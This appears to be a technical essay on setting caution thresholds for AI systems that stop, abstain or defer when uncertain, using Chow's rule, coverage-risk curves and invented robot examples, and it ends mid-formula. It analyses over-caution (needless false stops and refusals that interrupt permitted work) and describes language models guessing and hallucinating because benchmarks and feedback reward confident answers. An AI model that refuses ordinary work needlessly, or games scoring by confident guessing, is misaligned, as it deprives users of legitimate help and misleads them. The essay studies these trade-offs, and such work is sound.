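# Over-Caution in AI Systems That Stop When Uncertain: How to Set a Caution Threshold and Keep It Working

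## What a caution threshold does and why it stops too often

A caution threshold is a level of measured uncertainty above which an AI system stops doing its normal job. For example, a program that reads medical scans passes a doubtful one to a radiologist, a driverless car pulls over in thick fog, and a software agent asks its user before it deletes a folder. C. K. Chow worked out in 1957 when a classifier should decline to answer, and researchers have since studied the question as "selective prediction", "abstention" or "the reject option". Systems need a threshold because machine-learning models produce an output for any input, even one unlike anything in their training data, and are often confident when wrong.

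It is hard to decide where to set the threshold. A strict threshold stops the system over harmless things like wet pavement and fresh paint. Its owners, who are losing work, soon loosen it, but a loose threshold no longer restrains the system. Nearly every place where people use these systems is slightly new to the system, so a strict threshold stops it needlessly far more often than tests in familiar conditions would suggest.

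### Score, threshold, fallback

Suppose a delivery robot carries parcels along the pavements of a town. It runs a world model, a learned model that predicts the next camera image from recent images and the robot's next movement. Several times a second, the robot compares the predicted image with the real one. The size of the mismatch is its uncertainty score, a number that the system computes for each situation and that is higher when the system is less sure what will happen or whether it is right. The robot drives on if the score is below the caution threshold and stops if it is above. "Stop" here means any response that withholds the normal action, including abstaining, halting or deferring to a person. The fallback is what the robot does once it has stopped, such as waiting at the kerb, reversing a metre or calling a remote operator.

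*Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (Rabanser, 2025) defines the rule using a selection function g(x, f), which gives a score for an input x and a model f. If g(x, f) ≤ τ, the system returns f(x); otherwise it returns a rejection symbol. The system's coverage is the share of situations in which it acts. The formula doesn't specify the value of τ or what happens after a rejection, and most of the practical problems come from these two choices.

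In *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection*, Ho, Ginting and colleagues (2026) had a four-legged Boston Dynamics robot read industrial gauges. They trained one world model on video of successful inspections and another on video of failed ones, then scored each model's prediction of the next frame against the actual camera frame. The robot's fallback depended on which threshold the score passed. If the video looked like a known kind of failure, such as a pipe hiding the needle, the robot noted the gauge and returned to it at the end of the round. If a distant, blurry view matched neither model, the robot zoomed in and tried again. A second try took about three minutes, mostly because of network delay, so a needless stop caused only a short delay.

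A fallback can also be an action. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) describes a filter for a robot arm playing Jenga under a person's remote control. When the person's next move would lead towards the tower collapsing or a state that the world model could not predict reliably, the filter replaced it with a move that led back to familiar states.

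### Where the score comes from

The delivery robot's score is a prediction error. It is easy to compute, but it comes late because the robot must move before it can compare its prediction with what happened.

Disagreement among models is available earlier than forecast error. An engineer trains several models on the same data from different random starting points and compares their predictions. The predictions mostly agree where the data were plentiful and scatter where they were thin. Seo and colleagues' arm uses this scatter to assess a movement before making it. The two sources can be used alongside others. Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, used both forecast error and the spread that a single world model attached to its own forecast to monitor a two-armed robot handling data-centre cables.

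Any of these scores can be high for two different reasons. The system may lack experience of the situation, which researchers call epistemic uncertainty, or the situation itself may be random, which they call aleatoric uncertainty. On the standard account, more data removes the first kind but not the second. *Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (2017) gives the classic example of tree leaves moving in a breeze. A model cannot learn to predict each leaf's movement however long it watches, and the leaves do not matter to the agent anyway. A delivery robot that measures uncertainty by its error in predicting raw images will get a high score beside the same hedge every windy day.

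*Curiosity-Critic* (2026) uses a toy world where half the cells show 200 random bits, redrawn at each visit. The best possible prediction for each bit is one half, which leaves an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07, no matter how long training lasts. A caution threshold of 7 on this error would always stop an agent in those cells. Raising the threshold to 8 would let the agent continue, but it would also let it continue past any real surprise elsewhere that scored below 8.

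So the score should respond to missing experience and ignore noise. Seo and colleagues tested this in a simulated task where an arm pulls the middle block from a stack of three. With no filter, the arm failed in 41% of runs. With a score that mixed randomness with missing experience, failures fell to 18%, but 28% of runs ran out of time. With a score built to isolate missing experience, the failure rate was only slightly higher, at 20%, and just 8% of runs ran out of time.

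The line between randomness and missing knowledge is never sharp, though. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2019) points out that it depends on the model and its inputs. If the robot had a wind gauge, for example, some of the hedge's motion would become predictable. The position paper *Uncertainty Quantification Needs Reassessment for Large-language Model Agents* (2025) concludes that nobody can separate the two exactly. It cites experiments in which estimators of randomness detected unfamiliar inputs about as well as estimators of missing knowledge did.

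Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, finds a gap in the standard account. If all the training data come from one place, and nothing there carries information about a second place, then more data from the first cannot reduce the uncertainty about the second, though a single observation in the second may settle it. A million more trips in the robot's home town might teach it nothing about ice, while one winter afternoon further north would. Young also proves that disagreement among models can shrink to zero while the true uncertainty stays large, because models that share a training procedure can converge on the same guess. These results mean that low disagreement is weaker evidence of safety than it looks, but they are theorems about deliberately simple constructions, so a robot's makers have to test how badly its score suffers.

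### Two errors and one dial

A false stop is a stop when the normal action would have been fine. A missed stop is a failure to stop when the normal action is harmful or wrong. Seo and colleagues show clearly how reducing one increases the other, using a simulated car whose safe and unsafe states they could compute exactly. They chose a threshold from data, then raised and lowered it by the same amount.

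| Threshold | Safe states the monitor flagged | Unsafe states the monitor let through |
|---|---|---|
| Stricter by 0.3 | 15% | 4% |
| As calibrated | 7% | 5% |
| Looser by 0.3 | 2% | 57% |

Loosening the threshold reduced false stops by five points but increased missed stops by fifty-two. Tightening it more than doubled false stops and reduced missed stops by only one point. The exact figures are specific to this toy car, but the same tradeoff applies to any score. A score ranks situations from least to most uncertain, and a threshold cuts that ranking at one point. Because harmless and harmful situations overlap in the ranking, moving the cut to let a harmless case through also lets some harmful ones through. Ho and colleagues saw the same overlap in most of the scores they tried on gauge videos.

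The trade-off between coverage and errors improves only when the score orders cases differently. Rabanser shows that rescaling a score so that 0.8 means an 80% chance of being right does not improve the trade-off if the order stays the same. Adding information does help. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (2025) describes a monitor that combines two scores, one for how unfamiliar the camera's view is and one for how scattered the robot's candidate actions are. It raises an alarm only when both scores pass their thresholds, so an unfamiliar view does not trigger it if the plan is steady. Compared with using either score alone, this rule cut false alarms sharply and still predicted 91% of failures. The coverage–risk curve shows the error rate among the situations where the system acts, at each level of coverage. Changing the threshold only selects a different point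 on that curve, so reducing errors at the same coverage requires a better score.

### Rare hazards make most stops false

When hazards are rare, most stops are false even with a good score. In an invented example, the delivery company's robots carry out 100,000 tasks, of which 10 are hazardous. The monitor catches 90% of the hazards and stops falsely in 1% of the harmless tasks, which would be a respectable result in a laboratory. It therefore makes 9 correct stops and about 1,000 false ones.

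It catches 9 of the 10 hazards, but it also stops in 1% of the other 99,990 tasks, which is about 1,000 false stops. Only 9 of the roughly 1,009 stops are justified, or one in 112. Catching all 10 hazards would add just one justified stop. For half the stops to be justified, the false-stop rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11,000.

Published accuracy figures don't show what share of alarms will be real in ordinary use, because researchers fill their test sets with failures to have enough to measure. Two-thirds of Ho and colleagues' test videos showed a failed or unreadable inspection. Ward and colleagues evaluated their monitor in simulation on 2,048 failures and 512 normal runs. Such test sets are a sensible way to find out whether a score separates good runs from bad ones.

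The remote operator who answers the alarms learns that share quickly. After a hundred calls about nothing, the operator starts pressing "continue" without looking, and approves the 9 real hazards along with the false alarms. *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that false alarms cause needless shutdowns or train operators to disregard alerts. False stops therefore make the system somewhat less safe, in addition to wasting time.

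### Novelty is the normal condition

The 1% false-stop rate assumed in the example usually won't hold in service. The threshold is set using calibration data, the labelled cases on which somebody checked the score, and deployment differs from those cases in place, season, users and equipment. This is called distribution shift. In the example, the next district has red-brick pavements, autumn covers them in leaves, and a replacement camera has a slightly warmer colour balance. Ward and colleagues list changing surroundings, operators' habits, hardware wear and sensor drift as reasons why error rates measured at calibration may not hold later. If the shift raised the false-stop rate in the new district from 1% to 5%, the company would face about 5,000 false stops for the same 9 caught hazards. Robots that share a model also tend to fail on the same inputs, so one unfamiliar event can stop many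 of them at once, as the San Francisco blackout of 2025 did to driverless taxis.

Most of these differences are benign novelty, meaning the situation is unlike the system's past data but the normal action is still safe. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022), in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, distinguish inputs that are unfamiliar from inputs the system gets wrong. They brightened a set of test photographs in steps. At the first marked step, the classifier's accuracy dropped from 94% to 80%. A detector that flagged all the brightened photographs at that step would have correctly identified them as new, but it would have discarded four correct answers for each wrong one. Two steps later, accuracy was 38%, so most such stops would have been justified.

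They then simulated a perfect novelty detector across 27 datasets of unfamiliar images and two classifiers. It still rejected many correct answers on images that had only been altered. It also accepted errors on familiar-looking images, and typically missed more than 7% of the classifier's mistakes even where the unfamiliar images showed kinds of object the classifier had never learned. Stopping on novelty therefore produces both false stops and missed stops, even when the detection is perfect.

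In the robot experiments in *Task-Driven Detection of Distribution Shifts with Statistical Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021), ordinary detectors also raised alarms when the new environment was merely easier or had changed in ways that didn't affect the task. A detector that tracked whether the robot's performance had dropped flagged 0.1% of cases in the test with an irrelevant change.

How much novelty is harmless depends on the machine, and human intuition is a poor guide to it. Ward and colleagues caused failures in a simulated pushing task just by changing the block's colour from blue to orange, which no human worker would find harder. We can infer that most novelty is harmless to a deployed system, because operators would not keep using a delivery robot that failed on every new street. This inference is weakest in the first weeks in a new place, when novelty scores are also highest.

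### The order of the decisions

Someone who has to set a threshold faces a series of choices, and each needs the answer to the one before.

1. Put a price on a stop and a price on a mistake, in the same units. Without them "too cautious" has no meaning.
2. Measure how well the score separates harmless from harmful cases. If no cut gives a tolerable result, improve the score before going on.
3. Choose the level from calibration data.
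4. Find out what happens to that level when conditions change, with harmless changes among the tests, and decide how it will adapt.
5. Design the fallback, for one system alone and for a whole fleet that stops in the same hour.
6. Decide how the system will learn about the situations it avoids, since otherwise it stays uncertain about them.
7. Settle who may loosen the threshold, on what evidence, and who outside the company can object.

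The fifth decision, which fallback to use, affects the first, where to set the threshold. A stop causes little disruption if the robot just zooms in and looks again, but much more if it blocks a pavement until a van arrives. When the fallback changes, the operator therefore needs to reassess how disruptive a stop is and choose the threshold again.

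## Weighing the cost of stopping against the cost of a mistake

Chow (1957) wanted a character-recognition machine to refuse doubtful printed characters. He assigned a cost to each wrong reading, refusal and correct reading, and looked for the rule with the lowest expected total cost. Highleyman (1962) credited Chow with the general solution and used a simple version in which a correct reading has no cost and a refusal has a lower cost than a wrong reading.

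### Chow's rule

Suppose a stop costs C_s, a mistake costs C_e, and the normal action has a probability p of being a mistake. Acting then costs p × C_e on average, while stopping costs C_s for certain. Stopping is cheaper when

p > C_s / C_e

In an invented example, the delivery company loses 2 units each time a robot stops and 100 each time it makes a mistake, so the threshold is 2/100, or 2%. A robot facing a 1% chance of a mistake should drive on, because driving on loses 1 unit on average and stopping loses 2. At 5% it should stop. Doubling both losses leaves the threshold at 2%, so the company only has to decide how many stops are as bad as one mistake, which is 50 in this example.

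The 2% applies to each situation separately. Most of the situations where the robot acts carry a much smaller risk, so its average error rate will be well below 2%. At the threshold, stopping and acting cost the same on average. Acting in a hundred such situations would lead to about 2 mistakes, costing 200, and stopping in all of them would also cost 200. Chow proved a general version of this in a second paper, in 1970. As *Cost of postselection in decision theory* (2015) recounts, the slope of the curve that relates errors to refusals equals the threshold. The first stops prevent the most harm, and each further one prevents less.

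When some mistakes are worse than others, each kind needs its own threshold. *What are the Differences between Bayesian Classifiers and Mutual-Information Classifiers?* (Hu, 2011) gives the formulas for a choice between two classes. Suppose the penalty is 2 for passing a scan to a radiologist, 100 for missing a tumour and 10 for raising a false alarm (invented figures again). The program should call a scan healthy only if the chance of a tumour is below 2%, and report a tumour only if the chance that the scan is healthy is below 20%. It should pass all other scans to the radiologist.

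The rule also gives a quick check on a system already in service. If every worthwhile stop carries at least a 2% chance of a mistake, the share of tasks on which stopping is worthwhile cannot exceed the error rate the system would have if it never stopped, divided by 2%. Hellman and Raviv (1970), in *Probability of Error, Equivocation, and the Chernoff Bound*, derived this limit for two classes. The delivery company in the earlier example met 10 hazards in 100,000 tasks, so at these prices at most 500 stops could be worthwhile. Its monitor made about 1,009. Those stops cost 2,018 and prevented 9 mistakes that would have cost 900 in total, so the company would lose less money with the monitor switched off. The monitor would save money only if one mistake cost more than about 112 stops, as a collision with a pedestrian easily would but a scuffed parcel would not.

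We can also work backwards from a threshold to how much worse it implies a mistake is than a refusal. Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, had Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash answer questions about videos and discarded answers below a confidence cut-off. With a low cut-off, the system answered 98.7% of the questions and got 23.6% of those wrong. With a higher one, it answered 63.7% and got 9.4% of those wrong. Per hundred questions, the higher cut-off led to 35 more refusals and about 17 fewer mistakes, so it is the better choice if a mistake is more than about twice as bad as a refusal.

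All of this depends on knowing p. Chow assumed that the designer had the relevant statistics, but in practice the designer only has estimates. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when those estimates are wrong, Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off, and separate thresholds for each class do better. But the estimates don't have to be accurate everywhere. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that if a refusal is a fifth as bad as an error, the system only has to determine whether its answer is more than 80% likely to be right. It would answer whether the true figure is 88% or 96%.

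These costs are harder to weigh in unfamiliar situations. Hu separates refusals of ambiguous cases, which fall between known classes and which Chow studied, from refusals of outliers, which lie far from every class. A robot on a new kind of pavement is dealing with an outlier. Its uncertainty score may be high, but its makers have few past cases from which to estimate how often a score like that leads to a mistake.

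### When the person who takes over also makes mistakes

Chow's rule gives a stop a fixed price. But if the robot stops and calls a remote operator, the operator will sometimes get it wrong too. Let h be the operator's error rate on the cases the robot refers, and suppose the operator's mistakes cost as much as the robot's. A stop then costs C_s + h × C_e, and the robot should stop when

p > C_s / C_e + h

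If the operator makes mistakes 5% of the time, the threshold rises from 2% to 7%. At a 6% risk, acting costs 6 on average, while stopping costs 7, with 2 from the interruption and 5 from the operator's expected mistakes.

The company has to measure h on the referred cases, which are often hard for people too. An operator who errs on 5% of all cases might err on 15% of those, which would make the threshold 17%. An operator who presses "continue" every time repeats every mistake the robot would have made, so h equals p. Since p can never exceed p + 2%, stopping for that operator's approval isn't worthwhile at any level of danger.

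"Learning to defer" means training a system to work with a fallible helper. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, introduced the problem and proved that the older approach is a special case, in which the helper's expected loss is the same on every example. They describe a program that is bad at detecting a non-pigmented form of melanoma, working with a doctor who is even worse at it. The program should give its own answer in those cases, although it is unsure. They also argue that if the doctor's decisions are biased against some group, a less biased program should refer fewer of that group's cases. Their experiments support the idea but used partly simulated decision-makers, because data on real decisions were hard to get.

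*Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (Mozannar and Sontag, 2020) allows a fee for asking on top of the expert's errors, which gives the formula above. Its main argument is that engineers should train the classifier and the referral rule together. In its example, the classifier can only draw straight boundaries, and the expert perfectly handles the larger of two groups of cases. A classifier trained first, on all the cases, does badly on both groups, but one trained to leave the larger group to the expert can concentrate on the smaller group and do well. The advantage of joint training should be greatest when data or model capacity is limited.

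Work since then has mostly dropped the assumption of a single, unchanging expert:

- *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) develops theoretical guarantees for systems that choose among several experts.
- *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (2026) tests a system that learns whom to ask as it goes. In one experiment it chose among three groups of human image labellers, each good at different categories, with a fee equal to 5% of the cost of an error. It learned to send images to the more suitable group.
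- *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (2026) deals with experts who have limited time, so that the price of a stop rises with the queue. The system sees the right answer only for cases it refers, and only after a delay.
- *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (2026) takes up experts whose performance changes over time.

A company that measured its operators in one quiet week therefore shouldn't rely on 7% for long. If operator error rises to 10% late in a shift, the formula gives a threshold of 12%, so the robot should ask the tired operator for help less often. Relieving the operator is probably the better response.

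### False stops add up over long tasks

A software agent that repairs a program may take a hundred steps, and it can stop unnecessarily at any of them. If it does so at 1% of steps, and the steps are independent, the chance of finishing without an unnecessary stop is 0.99^100, or about 37%. The agent interrupts the other 63% of tasks at least once, which makes it tiresome to use even though its error rate per step is low.

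False stops probably aren't independent, since one odd feature of a task can trigger several. If they cluster, fewer tasks are interrupted, but those tasks are interrupted many times. The average is one false stop per task either way.

To interrupt no more than 10% of hundred-step tasks unnecessarily, the agent would need a false-stop rate of about 0.1% per step. Loosening the threshold at every step would achieve this, but it would also let more mistakes through, and those add up across steps too. If 0.1% of steps end in an uncaught mistake, almost 10% of these tasks contain at least one.

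It makes more sense to limit false stops across the whole task and allow more of them where a mistake would do the most damage. Suppose only five of the hundred steps can do lasting damage, such as sending a payment or deleting files. If the agent stops only at those five, it can have a false-stop rate of 2% at each and still interrupt fewer than 10% of tasks unnecessarily. If it could stop at any of the hundred steps, the rate at each would have to be nearly twenty times lower to interrupt the same share of tasks. But the list of dangerous steps can miss some. A harmless-looking edit can break something forty steps later, so the other steps still need a threshold, though one that makes the agent stop less readily.

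Budgets of this kind have a long history for single decisions. *Binary Classification with Bounded Abstention Rate* (2019) describes settings where nobody can quantify exactly how bad a refusal is but helpers can handle only a limited number, and notes that Chow's 1957 paper also solved that version. A system that could see every case at once would stop on the riskiest ones until the budget ran out. An agent meets its steps one at a time and can't rank them in advance, so its designer has to use records of past tasks to find a threshold that meets the budget on average. The budget shouldn't be a quota during a task, because an agent that had already asked two questions and had none left might then delete a database without asking.

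Bundling questions also helps. If the main drawback of stopping is the interruption, asking three questions in one message is little worse than asking one.

### Tests that give no credit for stopping

Developers judge language models largely by test scores, and the scoring rule sets the penalty for stopping. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests set this penalty far too high. The usual test gives one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". In Chow's terms, the penalty for stopping then equals the penalty for a mistake, so the threshold is 100%. Any guess with some chance of being right has a better expected score than "I don't know".

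"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examines ten popular benchmarks and finds that nine give no credit for abstaining. One of the nine is SWE-bench, where a model must write a software patch that passes a set of tests. The tenth, WildBench, can give partial credit, but its rubric may still rank "I don't know" below a passable answer with invented details.

Two hypothetical models can each reliably answer 60 out of 100 questions. On the other 40, the first responds "I don't know", while the second guesses and is right 8 times. The second gets more correct answers, 68 to 60, although it also gives 32 false ones.

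Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model, in the question itself, to answer only if it is more than t confident, and deducting t/(1−t) points for a wrong answer. If the model's chance of being right is q, its expected score for answering is

q − (1−q) × t/(1−t)

This is above zero exactly when q is greater than t. The penalty is 1 point for t = 50% and 9 points for t = 90%. For t = 75%, the formula gives 3 (the paper mistakenly prints 2). With a penalty of 3 points, the cautious model still scores 60, while the guesser falls to −28. The delivery robot's 2% threshold corresponds to t = 98% and a penalty of 49 points.

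This is Chow's rule with the penalties stated in the test. Some national exams have also stated their penalties, including India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT. Kalai and colleagues say that penalties should ideally reflect real harm, but that this is impractical because harm varies with the problem, the application and the users. They think even an arbitrary value of t is useful if the test states it, because one model can then do best at every value by adjusting when it answers. They also concede that their scheme treats all wrong answers as equally bad.

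*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) restates the argument and adds other causes of overconfidence, including training on human feedback that rewards confident answers even when they are wrong. If that is correct, new scoring rules would remove only part of the incentive to guess.

Two months before Kalai and colleagues published, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) described in *Beyond Binary Rewards* how they trained models to give a numerical confidence with each answer. They added a Brier score to the usual right-or-wrong reward. This score penalises the squared gap between the stated confidence and the outcome, so a wrong answer given with 90% confidence loses 0.81 points, and one given with 10% confidence loses 0.01. They report that accuracy and calibration both improved. I like that, in principle, a hospital and a quiz app can each apply their own threshold to the model's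 stated confidence.

Adoption is partly a collective problem, because a developer whose model abstains honestly will drop down the main leaderboards until their scoring changes. Kalai and colleagues want to change the established tests and are doubtful about adding new ones, because separate hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction", according to the 2025 AI Index report they quote.

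### When the costs are unknown or fall on different people

The obvious objection to weighing these costs is that they are usually unknown. Hu observes that the cost of errors may be known for a given application but the cost of refusals generally isn't, and calls the choice of costs a source of subjectivity. *Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* (2018) says that cost information is usually missing in practice. Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, add that the two costs may be in different physical units, as with injuries and minutes of delay. Stopping can also cause harm, for example when a robot blocks a wheelchair ramp, so its cost varies from place to place.

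A company can avoid comparing the two costs directly. It can fix the highest error rate it will accept and stop only as often as needed to stay below it, or it can cap the share of stops and make as few errors as possible. *MOBA* (2019) notes that capping stops requires setting only the costs of errors. But Franc and colleagues prove that both methods lead to the same kind of rule as Chow's, which is to stop wherever the expected loss passes some cut-off. A manager who caps stops at 4% has therefore implicitly set the cost of a mistake relative to that of a stop.

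I think it is better to state a range for how many stops are as bad as one mistake, and see which thresholds work well across that range. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a robot meets 10,000 situations. The risk of a mistake is 0.1% in 9,000 of them, 1% in 600, 5% in 300 and 30% in 100. The company and its critics agree only that one mistake is as bad as somewhere between 10 and 500 stops. The last three columns give the total harm, measured in stops.

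| Threshold | Stops | Expected mistakes | Mistake = 10 stops | Mistake = 50 stops | Mistake = 500 stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 60 | 600 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
| 10% | 100 | 30 | 400 | 1,600 | 15,100 |
| 2% | 400 | 15 | 550 | 1,150 | 7,900 |
| 0.5% | 1,000 | 9 | 1,090 | 1,450 | 5,500 |

The best threshold depends on how many stops are considered as bad as one mistake. The 10% threshold is best if the number is below 20, the 2% threshold from 20 to 100, and the 0.5% threshold above 100. Running without a threshold is worse than the 10% threshold at every value in the range, which rules it out. Someone who says 30 and someone who says 80 don't need to resolve their disagreement, because the 2% threshold is best for both. The 4% cap on stops also implies a value between 20 and 100.

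If we cannot narrow the range, the loss from the 2% threshold is at most about 44% above that of the best choice, while the loss from either of the other two can be nearly three times that of the best. This favours 2%, but not decisively. In absolute terms the 0.5% threshold is safer, since it wastes at most the equivalent of 690 stops, compared with 2,400 for the 2% threshold. People who worry most about serious mistakes will reasonably prefer the 0.5% threshold.

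A range helps less when the costs fall on different people. Say a mistake costs 100 in total, of which the company bears 20 and an injured pedestrian bears the rest. A company that counts only its own losses gets a threshold of 2/20, or 10%, which is five times looser than the 2% threshold that counts everyone's losses. The pedestrian, who loses nothing when a parcel is late, would want the robot to stop at any risk. Both apply Chow's rule correctly to their own costs. Using the total assumes that one person's injury can be traded against other people's late parcels, which a pedestrian who never ordered anything may not accept.

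## Measuring the trade-off between coverage and risk

The coverage–risk curve shows how many mistakes a system makes at each level of coverage. People who disagree about how bad a mistake is can still agree on the curve, and each can then weigh the mistakes for themselves.

### Coverage and selective risk, formally

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, adopted the name "selective classification" for classification with a reject option and put the trade-off between risk and coverage at its centre. Geifman and El-Yaniv (2017), in *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks*, brought the idea to deep neural networks. They define a selective classifier as a pair (f, g), where f(x) is the system's answer to an input x, and g(x) is 1 if the system acts on that answer and 0 if it stops. Then

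coverage = E[g(x)]

selective risk = E[ℓ(f(x), y) × g(x)] / E[g(x)]

Here E is the average over the situations the system meets, y is the right answer, and ℓ is the loss, usually 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. Multiplying by g(x) removes errors on cases where the system stopped, and dividing by coverage then gives the error rate among the cases where it acted. For the delivery robot, f(x) is the next movement, and the loss is 1 if that movement does harm.

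### Drawing the curve

Drawing the curve takes a set of labelled cases and some counting:

1. Run the system on every case with no threshold. Record the uncertainty score and whether the normal action was right.
2. Sort the cases from the lowest score to the highest.
3. Accept only the first case, then the first two, and so on to the end. Each step corresponds to a slightly looser threshold.
4. At each step, divide the number of accepted cases by the total to get coverage, and divide the errors among them by the number accepted to get selective risk.

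In an invented test, a system handles 1,000 cases and gets 100 wrong.

| Coverage | Errors let through | Selective risk | Risk with a perfect ordering | Stops | False stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100 | 10% | 10% | 0 | 0 |
| 80% | 40 | 5% | 0% | 200 | 140 |
| 50% | 10 | 2% | 0% | 500 | 410 |

A perfect ordering would put all 100 errors at the end of the list. Risk would reach zero at 90% coverage, with 100 stops, none of them false, and any stricter threshold would only add false stops. At 80% coverage, the real system makes 140 false stops and still lets 40 errors through.

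The first 200 stops prevent 60 errors, or one error for every 3.3 stops. The next 300 stops prevent 30 more, or one for every 10. Of the three settings, 80% coverage is best for someone who thinks an error is as bad as 5 stops, and 50% coverage is best for someone who thinks an error is as bad as 50 stops. These figures hold only if failures are as common in the test as in ordinary use.

A system with a low selective risk can still be very over-cautious. In the bottom row, the selective risk is only 2%, but 82% of the stops are false. Anyone who publishes a selective risk should therefore also publish the coverage and the number of false stops.

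### Why the order matters more than the probabilities

The steps above use the scores only to sort the cases, so rescaling them does not change the curve. Geifman and El-Yaniv apply this to the probabilities a neural network assigns to its answers. For a selection rule, these numbers only have to rank cases sensibly, even if they are not real probabilities, as some researchers object.

Calibration is a separate property. A confidence score is calibrated if, for example, 90% of the answers given 90% confidence are right. The system in the invented test is right 90% of the time, so it would be perfectly calibrated if it reported 90% confidence on every case. But those scores would not distinguish one case from another, so its curve would be flat at 10% risk.

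Some popular calibration methods do change the order of cases slightly. Temperature scaling divides a network's raw outputs by a constant before converting them to probabilities. Each probability depends on all the competing answers, so two cases can swap places in the ranking. Rabanser and Papernot (2025), in *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?*, expect only small gains from this. They advise against histogram binning, which gives all cases within a range the same score. The choice among tied cases is then random, so calibration may improve while the curve gets worse.

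A different score can change the curve much more. Geifman and El-Yaniv compared two scores for the same classifier on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. One was the probability of the top answer. The other came from running the network many times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its output varied. At 60% coverage, the error rate was 10% with the first score and more than 20% with the second. On two smaller image collections, the two scores did almost equally well, so a comparison on one dataset isn't enough to choose a score for another.

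Chow's rule needs a probability, and the curve can provide one. In the invented test, 60 of the 200 cases between 80% and 100% coverage were errors, so a case with a score in that range has about a 30% chance of being a mistake, whatever number the system reports.

### What keeps a real curve from the perfect one

Geifman and El-Yaniv's classifier for CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten classes, got about 6.5% of the images wrong. A perfect ordering would have removed every error at about 93.5% coverage. At 93.2% coverage, the real system still got 3.8% wrong. Its error rate fell to 1.5% at 84.7% coverage and 0.9% at 78.6%. To get below 1%, it had to stop on more than three times as many images as it would have got wrong. (They chose these thresholds by a method that guarantees a limit on risk, which belongs to the next section.)

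Rabanser and Papernot measure this gap at every level of coverage. If a is the accuracy with no stops and c is the coverage, the perfect ordering has an accuracy of 1 when c is at most a, and a/c above that. The gap is the perfect accuracy minus the real one. In the invented test it is 5 points at 80% coverage and 2 points at 50%. They attribute it to five sources:

- Some cases are ambiguous. They used image sets that several people had labelled and found that the curve was worst on the images people disagreed about most.
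- The model may be too weak for the task. On two image datasets, larger networks came closer to the perfect ordering than a small one did.
- The score may put cases in the wrong order. Averaging five separately trained networks narrowed the gap most in their comparison. Temperature scaling improved calibration but left the gap almost unchanged.
- The test may be too small. Ten errors in 500 accepted cases could come from a true error rate anywhere between about 1% and 4%.
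- Training may stop short of the best model, or deployment may differ from training. The second problem, distribution shift, needs a section of its own.

The first source limits how far any engineer can close the gap. If errors occurred purely at random, with the same 10% chance in each of the 1,000 cases, there would still be about 100 errors, but no score could predict them. The best possible curve would be flat. The perfect ordering is based on the outcomes, which are not available when a real score is computed, so part of the gap will remain however much the score is improved.

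Rabanser and Papernot present the five sources as an "error budget" whose terms add up to an upper limit on the gap. The sources are safer to use as a checklist because, as they acknowledge, the sources overlap: a stronger model usually also ranks its cases better. Their printed formula for a weak model with two classes is also flawed. It gives zero whenever the model predicts the first class, even if that prediction is certainly wrong, so the sum can be smaller than the real gap.

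An engineer can check how well the existing score orders answers by training a second model to predict, from the first model's internal features, which of its answers will be wrong. If the second model finds the errors better than the score does, the score is leaving out information that the system already has. If the second model does no better, the engineer should look for a stronger model, clearer labels or another sensor.

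### Reducing the curve to one number

Researchers who compare dozens of scores want to summarize each with one number, and the choice of number can change which score ranks best. The most common choice is the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage (AURC), which is the average selective risk over all levels of coverage. A lower AURC is better.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that this average gives too much weight to a few errors that the system makes with high confidence. They replace selective risk with generalised risk, which is the share of all cases, including those on which the system stopped, that end in an undetected error. In the invented test, the generalised risk is 10%, 4% and 1% at the three levels of coverage. The area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage,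 the AUGRC, is the average of this risk over every level of coverage.

System A, the system in the invented test, and System B each make 100 errors in 1,000 cases, but System B makes 10 of its errors among its 50 most confident answers. The areas are calculated as if errors were spread evenly between the points listed.

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in the 50 most confident cases | 1 | 10 |
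| Errors at 50% coverage | 10 | 10 |
| Errors at 80% coverage | 40 | 20 |
| Errors at 100% coverage | 100 | 100 |
| Selective risk at 80% coverage | 5% | 2.5% |
| AURC | 3.7% | 5.3% |
| AUGRC | 2.4% | 2.1% |

System A has the better AURC, but System B has the better AUGRC and lower risk at 80% coverage. A company that planned to run at 80% coverage and chose by AURC would pick System A and get twice as many errors as it would with System B.

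The disagreement arises because selective risk divides errors by coverage. Let r be an error's position in the ranking, from 0 for the most confident case to 1 for the least. The error counts at every coverage above r. In the AURC, dividing by coverage gives it a total weight of ln(1/r), which is 4.6 for an error at the 1% mark and 0.7 for one halfway down. In the AUGRC, the weight is 1 − r, or 0.99 and 0.5 for the same two errors. One argument for the heavier weight is that no usable threshold catches a very confident error. But that weight comes from dividing by small numbers and doesn't reflect how much harm the error does.

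Traub and colleagues also show how the AUGRC depends on accuracy and ordering:

AUGRC = (1 − A) × a × (1 − a) + ½ × (1 − a)²

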